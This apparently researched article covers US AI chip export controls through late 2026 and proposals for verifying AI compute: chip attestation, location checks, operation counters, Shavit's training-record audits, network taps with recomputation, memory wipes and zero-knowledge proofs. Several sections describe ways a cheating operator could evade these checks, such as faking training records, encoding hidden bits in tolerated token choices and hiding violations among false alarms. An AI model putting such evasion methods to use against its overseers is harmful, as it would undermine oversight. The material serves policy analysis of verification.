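The A100's die is 826 mm², which gives a performance density of 6.0. If NVIDIA cut the design into thirds, each piece would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would remain 6.0. Quarters would each have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the rule, though a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

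Exporters of somewhat weaker data centre chips could notify the government 25 days before a sale to China instead of applying for a licence, and officials could object during that time. This option covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just outside both ranges.

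| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Restricted in 2022? | Restricted in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but it reads from memory at 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A chip that is generating text often spends more time fetching a model's weights than calculating with them, so the H20 is much better at inference than you would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China as well.

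Consumer products were also reaching the limit. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300 and went on sale the same month the first AI chip rule came out. NVIDIA later made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### The rules in late 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of more powerful chips, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials previously presumed they would refuse licences for such chips. They now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The presumption of refusal remains for faster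 chips, such as NVIDIA's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The new TPP limit is more than four times the level at which a licence is required, and it seems to have been set to include existing products such as AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so manufacturers cannot design new chips to qualify.

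The January rule also limits the number of chips, which earlier limits on the speed of each chip did not do. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.

A laboratory test cannot show who will use a chip after it leaves the country. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres in other countries. A commenter raised this problem after the 2022 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. It then issued a rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

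This rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for AI chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced*, 2026). It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government fears smuggling, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expected much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres. Enforcing the rule will require knowing who a data centre's customers are and how much compute each uses, which is much harder to establish than a chip's speed.

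### Is a delay enough?

A defender of export controls could reply that the aim is to keep the United States ahead, so a control that delays a rival by two years may be worthwhile even if it later becomes obsolete.

Specialists gave this view some support in 2000, when they told GAO that some problems could not be divided among the computers in a cluster. If any of these problems were militarily important, a limit on individual machines could still work. A Defense Department official suggested controlling the specialised computers that could solve them. Manufacturers sold only about 300 of these computers a year.

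Limits on chip speed are less promising for AI training, because developers routinely divide it among thousands of chips. The limits mainly make training more expensive. Going by TPP alone, a company would need about 134,000 H20s to match 20,000 H100s, and it would have to house, power and connect them all. That could slow a rival considerably, but a government with enough money could pay for it. In 2023 the bureau asked for comments on a more direct approach, which would let up to 256 chips work together at full speed but exchange data with anything outside the group only very slowly.

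The delay so far has been fairly short. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which has the same TPP as the H100, until late 2023. Since January 2026 they have been able to buy the H200, which has the same TPP and faster memory, if the US government grants a licence. The rules kept chips of this speed off the legal Chinese market for a little over two years, and during that time some companies obtained smuggled chips or rented them abroad. The benefit of those two years is hard to measure. GAO had the same difficulty in 2000, when it found that the government had never properly assessed what other countries could do with the computers it was trying to withhold.

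Delay may justify an export control, but it is a weak basis for an agreement between rivals. The United States could rewrite its own rules whenever a new chip exposed a gap, but countries that had agreed on a limit would have to negotiate each revision. A country whose latest chips fell under the limit would have little reason to agree to a change.

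## Signed reports produced by AI chips

An American laboratory can test an AI chip before it leaves for China, but the US government has little direct evidence of where the chip goes next or who uses it. Chips could supply some of that evidence. Several recent chip models can produce a signed report about their own identity and software, a process called attestation.

Chipmakers developed attestation for cloud computing, where customers run private software on someone else's machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside it. Before sending any data, a customer can use attestation to check remotely that the environment is genuine. An auditor could make much the same check, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

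Intel and AMD build trusted execution environments (TEEs) into their processors. NVIDIA extended the idea to AI chips with the H100, whose "confidential computing" mode works with one of those processors.

### How attestation works on an H100

NVIDIA has not published a full description of its attestation process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using NVIDIA's patents, its open-source code and experiments on H100s. Attestation relies on digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one.

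1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Each chip has its own key, which nobody can change and only a security processor inside the chip can use. NVIDIA issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
2. At start-up, the chip runs a small permanent program that loads the firmware (the basic software that controls the chip) and checks NVIDIA's signature on it. The chip also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware at all. It combines its secret key with these measurements to create a second key for signing reports.
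3. A verifier collects a chain of five certificates that links the report-signing key to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of the last certificate, in case someone has tampered with the machine's software, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the others.
4. The verifier requests a report and sends a random number, which the chip includes in its answer (*EnclaveX* (2026) describes this step). Nobody can then pass off an old report as a new one. The signed report contains 64 records of firmware and settings, along with details of the software versions.
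5. The verifier obtains NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

The reference values are public, according to the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, so a verifier can make the comparison without NVIDIA's help. The verifier still has to trust that NVIDIA issued honest certificates and reference values. A cloud customer may accept that, but the Chinese government would have more reason to worry that NVIDIA had kept copies of the keys or approved special firmware for the United States.

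Outsiders cannot easily rule this out. Gu and colleagues tried to read more than four million positions in the H100's control registers and found that confidential mode hid all but 1,042 of them. NVIDIA has published little about what its registers do. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs in AI governance.

### What a signed report leaves out

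A valid report from a GPU shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip running approved firmware. The processor beside it produces a separate report containing a hash of the software it loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a verifier can check the two reports together. If a developer had promised to use a particular training program, the reports could show that the machine started with exactly that program.

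Someone would still have to find out what the program does, probably by reading code that the developer wants to keep secret. Even then, important computation might happen outside the TEE. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant in a TEE and confirms that it is the right software. The assistant sends every prompt to a language model on another company's servers, so the data leaves the protected environment.

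A report also doesn't show how much work a chip has done. A chip that has trained a model for a year can produce the same measurements as one that has just started. The same program might train a chatbot or a harmless scientific model, depending on the data. A company with 30,000 chips could submit genuine reports from 20,000 of them and omit the rest. To detect this, a verifier would need an independent count of the chips, perhaps from a registry.

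Until recently, confidential computing also covered too few chips at once to be much use for large models. Gu and colleagues had a machine with eight H100s but could use confidential computing on only one at a time. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can be protected in groups, with the links between them encrypted. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs across many machines, so a verifier would have to collect reports from all of them and confirm how they were connected.

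### Operation counters and metered licences

Researchers have proposed chip features that would fill some of these gaps. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the options in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drawing on a workshop of specialists from several fields. They think such features could help verify how much compute a developer used, how it connected its chips and where the chips were, and could also enforce rules. They left open many questions about how to build the features and called for more research.

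*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A stronger design would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor every instruction and all data going in and out. Researchers don't yet know how much this would slow the chip.

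If every chip had a trustworthy counter, a verifier could estimate training compute by adding up the chips' signed counts, without having to guess their utilisation. The developer would still have to divide the total among its models and decide which work to classify as training.

Designers could also use a counter to stop a chip. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie in which each chip has an allowance of operations and needs a signed licence from an outside authority to renew it. The design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which shuts off an essential part when the allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Under a different proposal, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1% of its normal performance.

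If each licence allowed 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP), an H100 at 40% utilisation would use one up in about 29 days, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 10,000 licences. An authority could therefore enforce a compute cap by limiting the number of licences it gave each developer.

It could also shut down another country's AI industry by refusing to issue any. Few governments would accept a rival having that power. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of an agreed group of governments, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

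### Limits on which chips can connect

Another approach is to restrict the connections between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on this idea in 2023. One version would limit links to any chip outside an approved group to less than 1 GB/s.

The restriction would be severe for conventional training. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. Sending one copy takes 0.9 seconds at 900 GB/s, the speed of the H100's connections, and 13.5 minutes at 1 GB/s.

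Newer training methods share results much less often. The scattered machines that trained INTELLECT-1 needed to synchronise only about once every 38 minutes. Startups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. A model of that size is 20 GB, so a copy would cross a 1 GB/s link in 20 seconds. Ansari rates built-in connection limits as speculative and notes that nobody has worked out which limit would prevent frontier training without harming other scientific computing.

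### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location checks are much closer to practical use. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). Since the signal has to go there and back,

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

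If the reply arrives within 4 ms, the chip is at most 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 ms to answer a server in Singapore. In practice, the reply would take at least 26 ms, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and network equipment adds delay.

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is near the server receiving it, as long as the chip's secret key is still inside it, because a smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A slow reply proves little, since network congestion can also delay replies. Several servers together can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

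Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An accuracy of 20 miles, which corresponds to 0.2 ms of round-trip delay, is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two data centres in the same city. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, so this check would not catch a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

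### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own software

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on covered chips. A House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

A version submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June allows a year instead. For exported chips, it requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Exporters might not need signed reports from chips to comply. The bill as drafted would accept data-centre inspections or company statements instead of a signal-delay check, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

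The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

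By 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass that bill within days (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)). If Congress keeps the June deadline, the requirement would take effect by about the end of 2027.

NVIDIA introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional tool in 2025. A small program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips, and the system estimates their location from this data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for newer companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". These companies could then verify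 the location of their chips for American export officials.

NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small number compared with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Voltgrid News also reports that NVIDIA supports attestation for the tool only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

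The tool is most useful against a careless or partly honest customer. A smuggler can decline to run the software, and NVIDIA would then have to notice that some chips it sold were missing.

### Who might tamper with a chip

NVIDIA designed confidential computing to protect customers from the companies that host their software. A verifier has a harder problem, because the party with a reason to cheat may own the chips and keep them in its building. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's system is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind.

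The danger depends on who is trying to cheat. A company that wants to avoid a fee or a reporting duty would mostly look for weaknesses in software. Ansari thinks existing methods, such as firmware that runs only with a valid signature, can in principle deal with software attacks. Physical tampering would be risky for a company because employees might report it and the penalty could exceed the savings.

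A well-funded criminal group in a country that tolerates it has less to fear and could attack some chips physically. If it needed only a few hundred chips, it could spend time on each one. Ansari doubts that adequate defences would fit in a security circuit of 40,000 transistors, given the space similar defences take up in smartcards and payment terminals.

A state could go further and use specialised laboratories to take chips apart and alter their circuits, but it would struggle to do this at scale because a large training run can use 20,000 chips, each with its own key. Ansari is more worried about the supply chain, where a state could introduce a hidden weakness into every chip of a given model. Both sides of an agreement between the United States and China would face this risk, since China would have to trust chips designed in America and the United States would have to trust reports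 from chips that China designed for itself.

Ansari argues that an agreement could rely on chips that can be altered, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors would later find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material. For example, a chip's enclosure might show damage when someone opens it, or erase the chip's secret keys.

Suppose that a state had altered 200 of the 20,000 chips in a data centre and inspectors examined 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one altered chip would be about

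1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the state had altered 10% of the chips, the inspectors would have about the same chance with a sample of 30. This assumes that they can recognise an altered chip and have access to every site where the state keeps its chips. A treaty could provide for that access, but export controls cannot rely on it, because a buyer of smuggled chips will not admit American inspectors.

### The time needed to add new features

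Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new mechanisms, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take about four more years. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

Governments can require such features most easily while a few companies make nearly all of the best chips. Ansari expects this leverage to weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one, as China builds more of its own chips and developers learn to train models on scattered hardware. Only the fastest schedule would meet the earlier date. These dates are rough, but the later the work starts, the more chips companies will have installed without the features.

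Gloria Z is more hopeful about TEEs, because companies already have commercial reasons to improve them. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use TEEs to show customers that the companies cannot read certain private data. Customers' demand for privacy should lead to better attestation, but they have no similar reason to want a chip that counts operations for a government or stops when its licence expires. An agreement in the next few years would probably have to rely on other methods, such as recording a data centre's network traffic and rerunning a sample of its computations.

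## Checking what a data centre computed

A signed report from a chip can show which software the chip started with, but not what it computed afterwards. To check that, a verifier can require the data centre's operator to keep records of its computations, then pick some records at random and repeat the computations they describe. If the operator cannot produce a record, or a repeated computation gives a different result, the verifier has a reason to investigate.

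### Shavit's scheme for training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model, set out the first full scheme of this kind. A government could use the scheme to check companies, or rival governments could use it to check each other.

1. At random moments, the firmware on an AI chip pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware stores a hash of it where the developer cannot change it.
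2. The developer keeps a training record for each model. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at different stages. The verifier receives only hashes of these files.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
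4. For each hash, the developer identifies the training record that led to those weights.
5. The verifier tests that record by re-running a few segments of the training.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds only a piece of it. Even a piece contains millions or billions of numbers, and the training data and settings determine their values almost exactly. Shavit thinks a developer would plausibly find it very hard to invent a different training history that produces the same piece.

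To test a segment, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data for k steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

‖W′ − W‖ < ε

Here W is the set of weights in the developer's record, W′ is the set the verifier gets, and the left side is the distance between them. The tolerance ε allows for small differences between honest runs.

The developer would not have to show its data to the verifier. It would load the files onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would check the files against the hashes, repeat the chosen segments and report whether they passed. It could also calculate the run's total compute.

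### How many checks a verifier needs

Re-running all of the training would double its cost, so the verifier has to rely on a sample. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

As with the inspection of altered chips, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment if 1% of the segments are false. That chance is about the same for a million segments as for 10,000. If a smaller share of the segments is false, more checks are needed.

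| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% is false | Chance of detection if 0.1% is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Repeated cheating is easier to catch. An operator who falsifies 0.1% of its work every day has a 74% chance of passing 300 checks on the first day, but only about a 5% chance of passing 300 checks a day for ten days.

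The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample and that checking a false segment always exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false segments they sample, 300 checks detect 1% cheating with 78% probability instead of 95%. Even 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Shavit applies similar reasoning to the inspection of chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and exceeds an agreed limit on a training run by 10²⁵ FLOP. Doing the extra training in 30 days would take about 3,900 chips running at top speed, or 3.9% of the total. If each chip copies its weights once every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,900 will have made at least one copy during the month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.7% chance of holding evidence, and inspectors need to examine about 62 chips for a 90% chance of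 finding some.

Copies of the model saved before a run passes the compute limit cannot prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. A verifier could compensate by setting the official limit at half the level it wants to enforce.

Worldwide monitoring would take much more work. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a single 10²⁵ FLOP run among them would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

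### Weaknesses of training records

The least certain part of Shavit's scheme is the claim that developers can't fake a training record. Shavit adapted this part from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. Shavit's problem is harder, because a cheating developer knows the true training history and may be willing to use more compute on a fake than on the real run.

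As a defence, Shavit suggests that the developer hand over hashes of its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the weights will be. He also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

The first defence is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. This was a minor problem in 2023, but it is more serious now that reinforcement learning can account for a large part of a model's training compute.

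The scheme also depends on firmware that most chips do not have. Even the right firmware can't easily distinguish training a neural network from other work, such as modelling the climate. Shavit accepts that owners would have to exempt some chips from monitoring until someone solves this problem. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners agreed to include.

### Recording the network instead of the chip

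*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, proposes a system that operators could add to existing data centres using mostly ordinary parts. The system is intended for an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China.

Cankaya assumes that neither side will trust the other's chips. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's design therefore gives each side its own computers and has them check each other.

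The evidence comes from network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. In a tap for an optical cable, the part that splits the light can be just two strands of glass fused together, which inspectors from both sides can examine under a microscope. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. Deutsche Börse, for example, installed 60 devices in Frankfurt that tap and timestamp its network traffic.

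A check on a chatbot's answer would work like this:

1. A user's request enters a group of servers, and the answer leaves through the same cable. The tap computes hashes of everything that passes in either direction.
2. The hashes go to both the verifier and the operator. They act as commitments, because they do not reveal the traffic but the operator cannot later swap in different traffic without changing them. The operator also computes the hashes itself, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
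3. The operator stores the traffic and writes a log of what each part contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must load the matching traffic into an auditing cluster, which is inside the data centre and has no outside connection.
5. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have their own computers in the cluster. These check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the computation and apply the agreed rules. A result leaves the cluster only if all of the computers agree.

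If the operator can't supply the traffic, or it doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check outright. A recomputation that gives a different answer is more ambiguous, since the cause might be a false log or a technical fault. If the parties' computers produce different results, nothing leaves the cluster and an investigation begins.

Repeating a large model's work takes fast AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya suggests giving these chips only the inputs, while a much simpler device holds the operator's claimed output and compares it with the chips' result. A compromised chip then cannot copy the claimed output, which it never receives.

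*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a tap built on the same principle, with processors from both sides checking each other's hashes. It does not cover which kinds of work an agreement should allow or how to find chips that the operator has not declared. Cankaya also treats undeclared data centres as a separate problem, and accepts in the discussion below the draft that trusted tracking of chips has to come first.

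Where to put the taps depends on what the verifier wants to check. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps can capture traffic both within a data centre and across its boundary. For inference, a tap could record the traffic entering and leaving a group of a few hundred chips, since little more than text and model files needs to pass in or out. Training is harder to record because thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data over much faster links, so verifiers might have to sample that traffic at random.

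Cankaya's design collects evidence about each computation rather than relying on a total such as training FLOP, or on the share of compute used for training. Neither figure would be enough to rule out a secret project in a data centre that also does permitted work. A verifier could still calculate a total from the evidence, but would have to check the individual computations before trusting the total.

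### Why repeated computations can differ

Two runs of the same AI model can give slightly different numbers even when nobody cheats. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 up to 101.

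AI chips split long sums among many circuits. How they split them can depend on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Different splits can give very slightly different results. A language model writes one token at a time, using a list of probabilities to choose each one. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

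Cankaya's solution is to repeat the additions in their original order. The operator would record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among its chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya has used this approach to reproduce the exact output of Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The auditing cluster can use a different type of chip by running software that imitates the operator's chip, but this software is an unoptimised prototype and may be slow for a frontier model.

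A commenter on the draft objected that exact repetition requires every part of the software to behave predictably, including code that chip companies keep secret. The commenter added that this burden might push serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step builds on the last. Thinking Machines, an AI company that makes its own training runs repeatable, puts the overhead at about 5%.

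Other tests allow small differences. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so in DiFR, one such test, the verifier uses the same random numbers as the operator. The verifier feeds the finished text through the model, which is faster than generating it again, and checks whether those random numbers lead to the same tokens. An honest operator's tokens should differ from the verifier's only where two tokens were nearly tied. If the operator secretly used another model, or a compressed version of the right one, the mismatches should be larger or more frequent.

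A tolerance for differences also lets a dishonest operator hide some information. Suppose the operator can choose between two acceptable tokens once in every 1,000 tokens. Each choice could carry one bit, so a billion tokens could carry a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which is eight million times as much. This tolerance would therefore not matter to a verifier worried about stolen weights, but it would leave plenty of room for a short secret message.

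### Unexplained chip time and memory

Recomputation tests only the work that an operator has declared, so the verifier also has to find out whether the same chips did anything else. Cankaya proposes estimating how much the chips could have done and comparing this with the log. If the chips could have generated 100 million tokens in an hour but the log accounts for only 70 million, they may have been idle for 30% of the time or done undeclared work. Commercial operators keep spare capacity for busy periods, so a gap of this size would not by itself prove undeclared work.

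Checking memory can narrow down what a data centre computed, because a secret training run has to store its updated weights somewhere. To wipe a machine's memory, the verifier fills it with random data, then checks that the data is there by asking for randomly chosen pieces and timing the replies. Random data can't be compressed, so if the machine is also storing something else, some of the random data must be elsewhere and will take longer to fetch. A machine can read its own main memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds, compared with one or two for another server's memory and at least three for a very fast disk. Cankaya says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on a data centre's network can tell one server's memory from another's.

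*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports early experiments with NVIDIA H200s. The firm estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes.

A 43-minute wipe every day would take 3% of a machine's time, which a company might accept. However, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that developers would lose newly trained weights before they could move them to other servers. It also considers recomputation strict enough to keep hidden communication below 0.01% of capacity, and checks that account for more than 95% of computation. Any one of these measures would probably make training with current methods infeasible, but no demonstration has reached the required level.

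Information could also leave a data centre without passing through a tap, for instance as radio signals or along power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and deliberate interference could keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak. The auditing cluster needs much stricter protection, because it contains computers that belong to the verifier and handle the operator's secrets. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there.

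### Pilots and simulations

Interest in these tools grew in 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of NVIDIA H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and also publishes negative findings, so its results should be more useful than a developer's own demonstration.

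The article gives no error rates or overheads for either project. A negotiator would need to know how often honest work fails a check. With 10,000 checks a day, even a 0.1% false alarm rate would leave investigators with about ten false alarms daily.

False alarms matter most for rules about how people use a model. Cankaya proposes having AI "inspector agents" read samples of traffic and look for banned uses, and several commenters on the draft expect these agents to raise many false alarms. A cheater could hide violations among the false alarms or wait for the verifier to start ignoring alarms. A rule that operators may run only models on an approved list is much less prone to false alarms, because checking a model against a list requires no judgement about what its output means.

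*Fides*, an open-source software testbed, includes a simulation of a cheater who hides one training step in each period of what is otherwise inference. Random checks have about a 46% chance of exposing the cheater in any one period and more than a 99.7% chance over ten periods. In one run, the software caught the cheater in the third period. The activity records are artificial, and the developers did not design the program that classifies them to withstand a determined opponent. The simulation therefore confirms the sampling arithmetic but provides little evidence of how well the method would work in a real data centre.

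Much of the engineering has not started. *Fides* summarises a status report in which Amodo Design lists 17 areas of work that taps and recomputation require and rates only four as active.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could prove that a particular model gave a certain answer to a request while keeping the model's weights, the request and the answer secret. The two sides would no longer need an auditing cluster, which is the most sensitive part of Cankaya's design. He treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup because they still take a lot of computation.

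Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the pass itself requires about 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP. An A100 at 40% utilisation could do that in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long as the computation.

Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computing needed. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. Using 100 of those GPUs, the company could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, which could still be almost 5 million a day. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya extrapolates that each proof would take ten times as much computing.

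Zero-knowledge proofs face two obstacles besides cost. They work with whole numbers, so they do not directly reproduce the rounding that happens on an AI chip. A proof may therefore describe a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. Most current systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a company may want to keep secret.

Proving facts about training is harder still. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a method that would let a developer prove how much compute a training run used without revealing its data or weights. They argue that the overhead must stay below 10% for developers to accept it. At zkLLM's ratio of 2,000 to 1, a developer that limited this overhead to 5% could prove only one part in 40,000 of its computation.

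### Approving models or checking training

These methods are closer to working for inference than for training. This has led to a dispute about whether an agreement could rely on checking inference alone.

The best-known plan of this type is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. AI Futures Project calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a minimum standard for judging other proposals.

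Under the verification plan, monitored chips would run only approved models with approved code. Operators would remove the fast network that racks of chips use for training and would periodically wipe the chips' memory. Verifiers would record each rack's inputs and outputs and recompute a sample of the outputs.

The case for this approach is that inference comes in small, separate pieces. An answer depends on a fixed model and a request that rarely exceeds a few megabytes. Training a model with a trillion parameters, by contrast, means repeatedly updating at least a terabyte of weights and sharing the changes among many racks. A rack limited to sending 10 megabytes per second would need about 28 hours to send a terabyte, but it could still send more than 2 million tokens of text every second. Verifiers would only need to confirm that an approved model had produced the output, so they would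 not have to study a company's training methods.

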